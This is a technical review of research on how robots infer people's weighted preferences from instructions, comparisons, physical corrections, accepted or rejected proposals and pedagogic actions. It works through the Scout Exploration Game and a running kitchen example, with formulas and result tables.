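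Instructions are the cheapest for the person and the only evidence here that can name an objective outright. "Quietly, please" tells the robot which weight to raise, though not by how much, and the robot has to guess an exchange rate that the parent never stated. (Accepting or rejecting the robot's proposals during a task is another source of evidence, and people sometimes act partly to teach the robot. Both need methods of their own.)

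### One policy that accepts any weights

The robot also has to act on the weights, and training a new policy for each person would be slow. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2024) train a single policy that takes the weights as an input. One of their motivating examples is a robot that has to find something at midnight without disturbing a child who has just fallen asleep.

The policy controls a simulated robot that searches houses for an object, such as an apple, with five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and safety, which mostly means not bumping into things or getting stuck. Each training episode starts with five random weights that sum to 1. The policy receives these weights along with the camera image and the object's name, and its reward is the weighted sum of the rewards for the five objectives. Training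 lasted 130 million steps in 10,000 houses and covered so many weightings that changing the policy's behaviour afterwards only required changing the weights in its input.

Hwang and colleagues tested the robot in 100 episodes in unfamiliar houses, and its behaviour generally followed the weights, with side effects. When exploration had four times the weight of each other objective, the robot found the object 68% of the time. When safety had the extra weight instead, the robot scored much better on safety but found the object only 50% of the time. Its searches were also shorter, at about 52 steps instead of 159, so it had probably learned to avoid collisions by ending the search early. Success wasn't one of the weighted objectives because Hwang and colleagues assume everybody expects it, but a user who asks for a careful robot might not expect it to fail so often.

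With the policy fixed, learning a person's preferences means finding five numbers. Hwang and colleagues do this in three ways:

- From a demonstration, they search for the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the same actions as the person.
- From comparisons, they find the weights that best explain which routes the person preferred. They also try comparing groups of routes, where every route in a group comes from the same weights. Each answer then rules out part of the range of possible weights.
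- From a written instruction, they ask ChatGPT to produce the weights, given a description of the task and the objectives.

They collected input from people for five scenarios and used cosine similarity to compare the inferred weights with weights chosen by experts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. Five participants then read a scenario and saw two routes, one generated with the weights inferred for that scenario and one with the weights for another. The win rate is the fraction of times they preferred the matching route, so guessing would give about 0.5.

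| Input | Amount | Similarity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| Comparisons of single routes | 50 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Comparisons of single routes | 500 | 0.897 | not reported |
| Comparisons of groups of two | 25 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Comparisons of groups of five | 10 | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| Written instruction | 1 | 0.614 | 0.600 |

Group comparisons did best on both measures, but the similarity scores make all the methods look better than they are. With five objectives, a robot that ignores the person and weights them all equally always scores at least 0.447. Fifty comparisons of single routes produced a lower score than that. They also produced the most uneven weights, as one would expect from a method that picks the best-fitting weights after too few answers. Averaging over the robot's whole belief would have given more even weights.

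Comparing routes in groups also saves the person less effort than it seems to. The person gives fewer answers when the groups are larger, but still has to watch 100 routes in total, whether making 50 comparisons of single routes, 25 of groups of two or 10 of groups of five.

The instruction result is perhaps the most interesting for a household, because a single sentence gave the second-highest win rate. But that result came from the best of four ways of prompting ChatGPT, and the other three scored between 0.482 and 0.530 on similarity. Newer language models may do better. Even at the highest win rate, 0.650, participants preferred the wrong scenario's route about a third of the time. The method also assumes that preferences are fixed and that a weighted sum describes them, so it could never learn that a parent wants plan C.

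### Learning what each value means

Hwang and colleagues wrote the formulas for safety and exploration by hand. This is harder for an objective like comfort, where the robot has to learn both what counts as comfortable and how much the person cares about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate these two problems. They assume that people in a given setting roughly agree on what each value means but rank the values differently. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) similarly models experts as sharing one set of features, with each expert having its own weights on those features.

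In one example, a driver cares about efficiency (here, speed) and sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts double, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway even though the city route is more efficient and efficiency matters more. The robot therefore needs to know how much better one route is on each value, as well as which is better.

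Their first algorithm learns these scores. For each value, it receives pairs of action sequences with a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. A neural network assigns a reward to each step, and training adjusts it until the summed rewards reproduce those numbers. If the training succeeds completely and a chain of comparisons links all the sequences, the learned totals differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect any ranking.

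The second algorithm learns the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a guess for the weights, computes the policy that a person with those weights would follow, and counts how often that policy would take each action in each state. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between these counts and the observed person's, and repeats the process.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated agents in two settings. In Firefighters, an agent responds to a fire in a high-rise and balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving people whatever it takes). In Roadworld, drivers travel through a network of 714 road segments from Shanghai and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

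The first algorithm received 10,000 comparisons per value in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. Its learned scores ranked new pairs of sequences correctly more than 98% of the time in Firefighters and every time in Roadworld. The second algorithm used those scores to recover the firefighters' weights to within about 0.002. In Roadworld it reproduced the drivers' behaviour exactly but got several of the weights wrong.

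These results come from ideal conditions. No family will answer 10,000 questions about what comfort means, although Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that rating each option on a simple scale could replace the precise numbers. The agents actually followed weighted sums, and the second algorithm worked from their complete policies, whereas a robot in a home might have only a small sample of behaviour, such as six dinners.

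A follow-up by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, deals with groups. The method learns one shared meaning for each value and clusters people who weight those values similarly, with a separate policy for each cluster. It uses comparisons throughout, partly because observed behaviour may only separate the best options from the rest. A household robot could use a cluster as a sensible prior for a new user, but it might then treat the user as typical of a group they don't quite belong to.

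### Different weights that predict the same behaviour

One of the Roadworld drivers had weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency. The algorithm inferred weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, which still produced the same routes, because the road segments that save time in this network usually save fuel too. A driver who cares only about time and one who cares partly about fuel therefore take the same roads, and observing more of the same trips can't distinguish them.

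Inverse reinforcement learning is generally ambiguous because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) describes maximum entropy methods as handling this ambiguity by maximising entropy over the possible explanations. This gives a principled way to choose among the explanations, but it adds no evidence about which one is correct.

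This doesn't matter if the behaviour is right and the options stay the same, but it can matter when the options change. Suppose the city opens a new road that is faster and equally comfortable but burns a lot of fuel. The real driver would take it however much fuel it used. A robot with the inferred weights would refuse if the road used more than about three extra units of fuel for each unit of time saved. The tests already showed a small sign of this difference. When the algorithm had to rank random routes instead of choosing the best one, it disagreed with this driver about 5% of the time.

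The same problem arises in kitchens. Hand tools are quieter than a food processor and easier to wash, so a robot that sees the parent choose them every night can't tell whether the parent cares about noise, washing up or both. It will need to know if somebody buys a food processor that is silent but has eleven parts to wash.

The weights can also be hard to estimate separately from β. A parent with a speed weight of 0.9 and β = 0.5 picks A over B about 96% of the time, and so does a parent with a speed weight of 0.6 and β = 2. The first parent has a stronger preference but chooses less carefully, and no number of choices between A and B will distinguish the two. Choices between A and C would, because the first parent picks A about 89% of the time and the second about 97%. A robot can often solve this problem by finding options for which the competing explanations predict different choices.

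### Objectives missing from the robot's list

A missing objective can make the robot confidently wrong. Suppose the parent picks plan A twice because the food processor chops the onions finely enough for soup. The robot's model doesn't include texture, so it attributes both choices to speed and becomes 99% sure that the parent's speed weight is 0.8.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem with a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from being pushed. In the paper's example, a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to her, and the push also happens to lower the cup slightly. Because the robot has no objective for distance from people, it infers that she wants the cup nearer the table.

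Their remedy relies on effort. If she had wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed it straight down. A mostly sideways push is a wasteful way to lower a cup, so she probably wanted something else. The robot computes the smallest push $u_H^*$ that would have changed its known features by the same amount, compares it with the actual push $u_H$, and estimates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

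where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. With $k = 7$, a push with a squared effort of 10 gives $\hat\beta = 3.5$ if the cheapest alternative costs 9, but only 0.44 if it costs 2. From earlier examples, the robot has learned which values of $\hat\beta$ go with pushes about things it knows. It uses this to estimate the probability $p$ that the present push is one of them, and scales its learning accordingly:

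$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\, p\, \left(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right)$$

The last bracket is the difference in features between the corrected path and the robot's original one, and α is the learning rate. The sign is negative because θ weighs costs here. When $p$ is 1, the robot learns as usual, and when $p$ is near 0, it barely changes its weights.

Bobu and colleagues tested this method with twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, who physically corrected a real robot arm in four cup-carrying tasks. In two tasks, the robot knew about the feature that needed correcting, and the new method did about as well as ordinary learning. In the other two, the robot didn't know about the feature, and the new method kept its paths significantly closer to what the person wanted than ordinary learning did. Participants also reported less unwanted learning. They didn't report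 that the robot understood or completed the task better, which makes sense because it had only avoided learning the wrong thing.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the approach to demonstrations. In both cases the robot's doubt depends on how inefficient the person's input looks, which can mislead it. Someone with a tremor or a weak arm may push inefficiently even when the robot already models the objective behind the push, and the robot will then learn less from them than it should. Input can also look efficient when it serves an objective the robot lacks. If the person pushes the cup straight down to keep it clear of a lamp, the robot will confidently infer that she wants it near the table. The same happens when the parent picks plan A for the sake of the soup, because a parent in a hurry would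 also pick A.

Lowering confidence is much better than learning from all human input. But the robot also needs to find out what is missing, and Bobu and colleagues note that a single correction provides very little data for that. A spoken explanation might be enough, if the robot can connect "not so near me" to something it can measure.

### Instructions that rest on mistaken beliefs

Suppose the parent says "as fast as you possibly can" because the robot took two hours to cook dinner last month. An update has since let it cook quietly in forty minutes. If the robot takes the instruction literally, it will infer that the parent gives speed a very high weight and start the food processor. The parent was compensating for a slow robot and would have been happy with the quiet forty-minute dinner.

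Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Goal Alignment* that this kind of mismatch is a basic cause of badly specified objectives. People choose what to say by predicting what the robot will do with it, so an instruction reflects their beliefs about the robot as well as their wishes. In their example, someone asks a robot to make tea by fetching the ladder, climbing it, taking the good tea leaves from the cupboard and brewing them. The robot can't climb ladders. If it falls back on the literal request for tea, it will use the poor leaves within reach.

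Their algorithm works out what the person expected to happen. The robot simulates the suggested plan in a model of what the person *believes* the robot can do, and looks at the end state, which includes tea, good leaves and a used ladder. The true goal $G^*$ must include the stated goal $G_H$ and can't go beyond this expected end state $S^H$:

$$G_H \subseteq G^* \subseteq S^H$$

If the robot can achieve the whole expected end state another way, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, such as whether the person minds if the ladder isn't used. It favours questions about facts that would explain the effort in the plan. A person wouldn't normally fetch a ladder just to make tea, but might fetch one to reach good tea leaves, so the leaves are probably part of the goal.

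The tea example took 4.2 questions on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan also ran 25 standard planning problems in which they deleted part of the goal and gave the simulated person wrong beliefs about the robot. In 13 of these, the robot needed no questions. Harder problems could need many, and one about planetary rovers averaged 29. When there were few facts to ask about, the method saved few questions compared with asking about everything. The tests involved no human participants, the simulated answers were always correct, and the robot had a full model of the person's mistaken beliefs. The last assumption is the least realistic, since people rarely tell a robot what they wrongly believe about it.

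When a person has several objectives, there may be no single set of weights for the robot to infer. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) extends the argument to reward functions, noting that there may be no single function that satisfies the person's expectations both in the world as they imagine it and in the world as the robot knows it. The parent's weights on speed and quiet might suit dinners made by the old robot but be wrong for the new one.

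Comparisons have an advantage here because the robot can show the parent what it would do under two plans, with realistic times and noise levels, so the parent doesn't have to predict its behaviour. Showing the quiet forty-minute dinner next to the noisy twenty-minute one would correct the parent's belief, and the parent's choice would reveal something about the weights.

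## Learning priorities from accepted and rejected proposals

A robot can also show a person its plans during a task by proposing what it would do next, which the person then accepts or rejects. Answering is usually quick, and an acceptance moves the work forward. But a yes or no carries little information, and the robot has to work out what each answer implies about several objectives at once.

The fullest test of this idea with human participants is the Scout Exploration Game, a computer game that Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*.

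### Three scouts and a commander

Three simulated robot scouts must find a safe path from the bottom right corner of a 20 by 20 tile map to the top left. A scout can see what is on a tile only when it comes close. Some tiles hold gold bricks, and others hold suspicious devices wired together in loops. A human commander follows the scouts' progress on a screen but can't steer them or see parts of the map they haven't uncovered.

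The team has four objectives along the way: saving time, investigating the devices, exploring tiles and collecting gold. Only the commander knows their weights, which sum to 1, so the game is close to an assistance game. Each commander is given one of seven sets of weights. Four have one dominant objective, two have a pair of equally important objectives, and one gives weight to every objective except collecting gold.

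A round goes as follows:

1. The scouts observe nearby tiles and update their belief about the rest of the map.
2. They choose the team plan that scores best under their current estimate of the weights.
3. Each scout proposes its own part of that plan, and the commander accepts or rejects each of the three proposals.
4. The scouts update their estimate of the weights.
5. They move. A scout with an accepted proposal follows it as far as the terrain allows, and a scout with a rejected one makes a new plan using the updated weights.

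The scouts can make only one set of proposals per round. If they could keep proposing until the commander agreed, the commander would in effect be choosing their actions, and they could finish the game without learning anything about the weights.

For the planning step, each team plan τ has a list of four numbers $\bar f(\tau)$, one for each objective. These are the results the scouts expect at the end of the game if they follow the plan, averaged over simulated guesses about the hidden tiles. The scouts pick

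$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\ \bar\theta^{\top} \bar f(\tau)$$

where $\bar\theta$ is their mean estimate of the four weights. Because the score is a weighted sum, its expected value depends only on this mean, so the scouts don't need to store a full probability distribution over the weights. They still can't check every plan. Yuan and colleagues put the number of team plans at $(20 \times 20)^3$, or 64 million, so the scouts compare a smaller set that they build with rules of thumb.

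### From an answer to new weights

The scouts start with a weight of 0.25 on each objective. To learn from an answer, they use a version of noisily rational choice with two options, including the proposal in the team's plan or leaving it out:

$$P(\text{accept } i \mid \bar\theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta_1 \bar\theta^{\top} \bar f(\tau_i))}{\exp(\beta_1 \bar\theta^{\top} \bar f(\tau_i)) + \exp(\beta_1 \bar\theta^{\top} \bar f(\neg\tau_i))}$$

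Here $\bar f(\tau_i)$ is the sum of the expected results of the candidate team plans that include scout $i$'s proposal, and $\bar f(\neg\tau_i)$ is the sum for the plans that leave it out. The more the proposal helps with heavily weighted objectives, the more likely the commander is to accept it.

The scouts then shift the weights in the direction that would have made the commander's answers more likely. Write $d_i$ for the difference $\bar f(\tau_i) - \bar f(\neg\tau_i)$, $p_i$ for the acceptance probability the scouts expected, and $m_i$ for the answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The update simplifies to

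$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \bar\theta + \eta\,\beta_1 \sum_{i=1}^{3} (m_i - p_i)\, d_i$$

where η is the learning rate. If the new weights are negative or don't sum to 1, the scouts move them to the nearest values that satisfy both conditions.

Suppose a scout proposes a detour to inspect a device. The detour would gain 2 points on devices, lose 2 points on time and change nothing else. At equal weights these cancel, so the scouts expect the commander to accept with a probability of 0.5. If the commander accepts, with β₁ = 1 and η = 0.05, the weight on devices rises from 0.25 to 0.30 and the weight on time falls to 0.20. If the scout then proposes a similar detour, the predicted probability of acceptance is 0.55. Accepting it would raise the weight on devices by 0.045, while rejecting it would lower that weight by 0.055, because a less expected answer changes the weights more.

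The formula treats the commander's three answers as separate judgements, but one answer may depend on another. If two scouts propose going to the same gold, a sensible commander accepts one proposal and rejects the other. The scouts could then infer from the rejection that gold matters less to the commander than it does.

### Why the commander gave this answer and not another

A commander can use an answer to teach the scouts rather than to judge the plan. Suppose the devices matter far more than the scouts realise, and one scout proposes a fairly useful route that skips a device. A commander judging the route on its merits might accept it, but one who wants to correct the scouts might reject it to raise the weight they give to devices. People may well do this when they know that a robot is learning from them.

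The scouts allow for it with a second update. With three proposals there are eight possible replies, from three acceptances to three rejections. The scouts work out how each reply $m$ would have changed their weights under the first update. They then assume that the commander tends to choose the reply that would bring those weights closest to the true ones, $\theta^*$:

$$q(m \mid \bar\theta, \theta^*) \propto \exp\left(-\beta_2 \lVert \bar\theta + \eta\, g(m) - \theta^* \rVert^2\right)$$

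The term $g(m)$ is the change that the first update would make after reply $m$, before multiplying by the learning rate. Yuan (2022), in *Communicative Learning*, his doctoral dissertation, derives the complete rule by asking which true weights would make the reply likely both as a judgement on the plans and as a correction of the scouts:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \bar\theta + \eta\, g(m) + 2\beta_2\eta^2\left(g(m) - \mathbb{E}_q[g]\right)$$

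The last bracket compares the actual reply with the average over all eight possible replies, weighted by their probabilities under $q$. Calculating $q$ requires the true weights, which the scouts don't know, so they use the result of the first update instead. In the detour example, with β₂ = 20 and only one proposal, the second update raises the weight on devices from 0.30 to 0.38.

Because of this shortcut, the second update moves the weights in the same direction as the first for any given proposal and answer. It can therefore strengthen the plain reading of an answer but can't reverse it. In practice, it works much like a higher learning rate that varies with the alternatives.

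The experiment can't show how much the second update helps, because every participant played with scouts that used both updates. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), where the method originated, offers some indirect evidence from a simpler task. People taught a program which tiles were good or bad in a 5-by-5 grid by repeatedly choosing the most helpful of ten arrows. One version learned only from the chosen arrow, while the other also considered the arrows the person had passed over. On every map, the second version learned the rewards significantly better from human teachers. It gained nothing from a simulated teacher that chose at random, because it interpreted arbitrary choices as intentional. A household robot could make the same mistake with a parent who accepts proposals while distracted by cooking.

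### Proposing the best plan instead of the best question

A program that can choose its own questions usually picks the one it expects to learn the most from. For yes-or-no questions, that is often one where both answers are about equally likely. The scouts instead always propose the plan they currently think is best. They also don't know the game's seven sets of weights. If they did, three well-chosen questions could in principle tell the sets apart in one round.

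Yuan and colleagues give two reasons against making the most informative proposal. It is usually also the one the robots are least sure about, so it can make them look unreliable. It also misleads the commander about the robots' current estimate of the commander's priorities. If the scouts instead propose their best plan and all three routes ignore the devices, a commander who cares about devices can see what the scouts have got wrong and reject the routes. In the kitchen, a robot that proposed running the extractor fan at full power just to test the parent's reaction would learn something about noise, but the parent might reasonably conclude that it had forgotten the child.

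The scouts may learn little about trade-offs that their favourite plans don't involve. The experiment had no group whose scouts asked the most informative questions, so it doesn't show whether scouts would learn more that way.

### How explanations improved the feedback

The participants were students at two Californian universities who played in a web browser for course credit. Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group saw the proposed routes on the map, with a sentence identifying which scout proposed each one. The second group also saw a brief explanation of each route's main benefit, such as being among the top 1% of sampled routes for saving time. The third group saw all of this plus the routes' drawbacks, such as less exploration and less gold, and how the scouts' estimates of the weights were changing.

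The scouts generated these explanations from templates. They left out points they had already made and adjusted the format according to how satisfied the participant was with earlier explanations. Every two rounds, participants used sliders to estimate the weights the scouts were using. The scouts never saw these estimates.

The final analysis covered 135 people, 45 in each group. The correlation in the table compares the scouts' ranking of the four objectives with the true ranking. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and random guesses would produce a score near 0.

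| Group | Mean rounds | Mean playing time (minutes) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 15.4 | 20.8 | 0.2 |
| Brief explanations | 16.4 | 22.5 | 0.4 |
| Full explanations | 16.2 | 32.3 | 0.5 |

The scouts learned significantly more from people who received explanations. The gap was present a quarter of the way through the game and lasted until the end. The difference between brief and full explanations wasn't significant.

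The scouts used the same learning method in all three groups and learned the weights only from acceptances and rejections, so the explanations must have worked by changing how people answered. A likely reason is that the acceptance formula assumes the commander knows how each proposal would affect each objective, which is hard to judge from a line on a half-hidden map. Telling people that a route saves time makes them answer more like the commander the formula assumes.

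From the middle of the game onwards, people who received full explanations also estimated the scouts' weights better than people in either of the other groups. Estimates improved over the game among people who received brief explanations too, but not among those who saw only proposals. This weakens the case for proposing the best current plan, because the plans alone didn't show people what the scouts believed. People seem to need at least a sentence of explanation.

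Yuan and colleagues suggest that a better understanding of the scouts didn't lead to better answers because participants may have been too busy following three scouts and a map to use the extra detail. They also note that, with only eight possible replies, a person could often find the best one without understanding the scouts very well. If this second reason is right, full explanations might help more in a system where people could also say what was wrong with a plan.

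Brief explanations seem a much better use of time than full ones when the aim is to teach the robot. Dividing mean playing time by mean rounds gives about 81 seconds per round with proposals only, 82 with brief explanations and 120 with full ones. Playing time includes answering the researchers' questions. A parent who is cooking would probably accept one extra line of text per proposal, but perhaps not an extra 40 seconds.

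*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) had already argued that robots should show people their current understanding of the reward, and that researchers first needed to find out which kinds of explanation work in which settings. The scout experiment compares two levels of detail in one setting, so it answers only a small part of that question.

Yuan and colleagues' exclusions also call for some caution. Of the 167 students who passed the initial test, 19 failed an attention check during the game. The researchers then removed another 13 as outliers on the alignment measure, the outcome the study was meant to test, which left 135. Seven of the 13 came from the full-explanation group, four from the proposals-only group and two from the brief-explanation group. If the scouts had learned poorly from those seven people, removing them would have made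 full explanations look better. The gap between 0.2 and the other two groups is probably too large for this to explain entirely, but an analysis of all 148 attentive participants would be more convincing. The study's dataset (2022) is public, so others can run one.

### What a rank correlation of 0.5 means

The correlation in the table is Kendall's τ (a different use of the letter from the plans above). It looks at every pair of objectives and asks whether the scouts put the two in the right order. With $P$ pairs in the right order, $Q$ in the wrong order and no ties,

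$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

Four objectives make six pairs, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 4.5 correctly ordered pairs on average. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 4.2 pairs, and 0.2 to 3.6. Guessing would get three pairs right on average, or 50%. Yuan and colleagues write that by a quarter of the way through, the scouts in all groups correctly ranked at least 60% of the objectives' importance, which matches a correlation of 0.2.

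*Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), a news article from BIGAI, a Beijing institute to which some of the researchers belong, describes the robots as aligned with the user's values as early as 25% into the game. The correlation had levelled off by then, but at a modest value. Even in the best group, the scouts still ranked about one pair of goals in four in the wrong order.

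Ties complicate the picture in the scouts' favour. Suppose the true weights are 0.7 on time and 0.1 on each of the others, and the scouts estimate 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. They have correctly found that time matters most, and the other three have no true order to find. But if τ is calculated by dividing by all six pairs, the scouts score only 0.5. *Kendall's τ-b* adjusts for ties. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as

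$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count the pairs tied in only one of the two rankings. In this example it gives about 0.71, which is still well below 1 for a very good estimate. At least some of the game's seven sets of weights contain ties, so the reported correlations may understate what the scouts had learned.

A ranking also leaves out how much more one objective matters than another. Parents with speed weights of 0.55 and 0.9 both rank speed above quiet. Plan A from the dinner example scores 10 on speed and 2 on quiet, while a slightly gentler plan scores 9 and 3.5. The first parent prefers the gentler plan, by 6.5 to 6.4, and the second prefers plan A, by 9.2 to 8.5. A robot's inferred weights could have a perfect rank correlation with both parents' weights, and the robot could still choose the wrong plan for one of them.

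For this reason, it may be better to compare rankings of behaviour than rankings of weights. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) does this with the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person compares many pairs of courses of action and says which they prefer in each, and τ-b measures how often the robot's reward function agrees. Errors in the weights lower the score only if they change which course of action ranks higher. The simulated drivers whose inferred weights were wrong but whose routes were right would score well as long as the test used ordinary trips. The score would still depend on which pairs the researchers chose.

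### Assigned weights on a safe map

The game showed commanders their weights as percentages, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted, and their priorities couldn't change while the scouts crossed the map. Assigning the weights let Yuan and colleagues measure how accurately the scouts inferred them, but it removed much of what makes people's preferences hard to infer. A parent isn't given weights, and may discover how much a quiet kitchen matters only after hearing the food processor.

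The scouts also used the simplest available model of value, a weighted sum, and the true score had the same form. Yuan and colleagues say that the method extends to other utility functions if the designer replaces the weighted sum and its gradient. The planning shortcut might need replacing too, because the scouts average the results over possible maps before they apply the weights. This could mislead them if a commander judged each mission by its worst result. Even with a weighted sum, storing only the mean weights has a drawback, because the scouts can't tell whether weights of 0.25 reflect a lack of evidence or strong evidence that all four objectives matter equally.

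Participants rated their confidence in the scouts and the likelihood of a harmful outcome. Their trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues point out that people had little reason to distrust the scouts, whatever the scouts explained, because they were certain to reach the far corner and unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake on the way. The results for trust might be quite different with a robot that could cause harm, for example by dropping a hot pan.

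The experiment also doesn't establish that better estimates of the weights led to better missions. Yuan and colleagues left the effect on task performance to future work. A future study could test this directly, because the game kept a score for each objective, and Yuan's dissertation describes the overall score as the sum of these scores, weighted by the commander's true weights. The effect could be small, because the same route sometimes both saves time and passes the gold.

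In the news article on BIGAI's website, Gao says the team also wants to try the method on more tasks and on physical robots. Two related later studies changed the set-up rather than repeating the experiment. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), people act on their own preferences instead of an assigned reward function. The robot updates a probability distribution over those preferences after each action the person chooses, so it keeps the uncertainty that the scouts discard. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) also assigns no reward, and its robot only recommends actions, while the person makes the final choice. Someone may reject a recommendation that fits their preferences because they doubt the robot, so the robot has to consider trust when it infers preferences. Both designs are closer to life in a kitchen than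 the scout game is, but they have no true weights to compare the robot's estimates with.

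## Interpreting people who act to inform the robot

A commander who rejects a useful route in order to correct the scouts is using the answer as a message. People can do the same with ordinary actions when they know a robot is watching, so the robot may need to interpret an action differently than it would if the person didn't know.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement and is learning whether it may also walk on the grass. If both are allowed, a person who ignores the robot is equally likely to take either. If this person takes the pavement, a robot that started at even odds becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is off limits. A person who wants to inform the robot would always cross the grass if that were allowed, so if this person takes the pavement, the robot can be certain that the grass is off limits.

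A *pedagogic action* is one that a person chooses partly to inform the robot. A *literal robot* assumes that the person acts as if alone, as in classical inverse reinforcement learning. A *pragmatic robot* interprets actions as possibly pedagogic. The literal robot concludes too little from the pavement if the person was trying to teach the robot, and the pragmatic robot concludes too much if the person had forgotten the pavement was there.

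### A shared way of reading actions

The most informative action for a parent depends on how the robot will interpret it, which depends on what the robot expects the parent to do, and so on without end. Fisac and colleagues avoid this regress by borrowing an idea from research on how people teach one another. They look for a fixed point, meaning a way of acting and a way of interpreting actions that fit each other:

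$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\right)$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

This is noisily rational choice followed by Bayes' rule, but the score $Q$ now depends on the robot's belief $b$ as well as the state $s$. An action scores well if it advances the task or if it leaves the robot with a belief that will make it more helpful later.

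The two equations depend on each other through $Q$, so the planner solves them together, starting at the last step of the task and working backwards. In each turn, the robot moves first and the person sees its move before choosing. The person must also know what the robot believes or be able to infer it from the robot's behaviour. Fisac and colleagues treat errors in that inference as part of the noise in the person's choices.

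Their test used a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. In one case the person wants soup, but the robot at first believes the goal is salad. The person takes exactly the same actions with a literal robot and a pragmatic one, and on the second turn the person waits. The literal robot learns too little from this to infer soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

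With four possible recipes, the team cooked the right one this often:

| Simulated person | Person acts as if alone, literal robot | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The person and the robot both change between the columns, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the robot's interpretation alone. No real people took part.

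There can also be more than one fixed point. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The reverse code, where blue means red and red means blue, would work equally well if both the person and the robot expected it. People tend to settle on the obvious code, but it isn't a better solution to the equations. In a kitchen, there may be no obvious code, since waiting could mean "soup" or "I'm looking for the salt".

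### A faster way to compute the solution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had turned the assistance game into a planning problem for a single coordinator. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a complete rule for the person, which specifies what the person would do under every possible goal. The number of options is

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$$

where $|A^H|$ and $|A^R|$ are the numbers of human and robot actions and $|\Theta|$ is the number of goals. With three actions each and six recipes, that makes 2,187 options per step.

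Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the planner doesn't need to search through the person's rules. The person knows the goal, and during planning the algorithm already has the robot's intended response to each human action. It can therefore calculate what the person would do. For a robot plan σ that starts with action $a^R$ and continues with plan $\sigma(a^H)$ after the person does $a^H$, the calculation has two parts:

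$$Q_H(s, a^H; \theta) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, V_{\sigma(a^H)}(s'; \theta)$$

$$V_\sigma(s; \theta) = R(s; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid Q_H)\, Q_H(s, a^H; \theta)$$

The first line scores each human action by its consequences, including the robot's response. The second averages those scores, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each action. Planners call such a backward step a Bellman update. The coordinator now chooses only among the robot's actions, so it has three options instead of 2,187. Malik and colleagues prove that the method still finds the best robot policy when the person is perfectly rational. The method can also use models of noisily rational people and other models in which choices depend on $Q_H$.

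In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in about a third of a second. These problems are small, and exact planning still takes a lot of computation as tasks grow.

In the solutions, a person can signal what they want by doing nothing. Suppose the person wants either a sandwich, which takes one portion of meat and two of bread, or a soup, which takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, which rules out the sandwich. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Preparing bread would be useful, but it wouldn't distinguish the sandwich from the soup, which also contains bread.

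Malik and colleagues tested this with twelve people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Each person cooked on screen with a pragmatic robot and a literal one, once for each number of possible recipes from two to five. Across all tasks, the pragmatic robot's advantage wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was significant with five recipes, but that comparison includes only twelve attempts per robot. Ten of the twelve people preferred the pragmatic robot.

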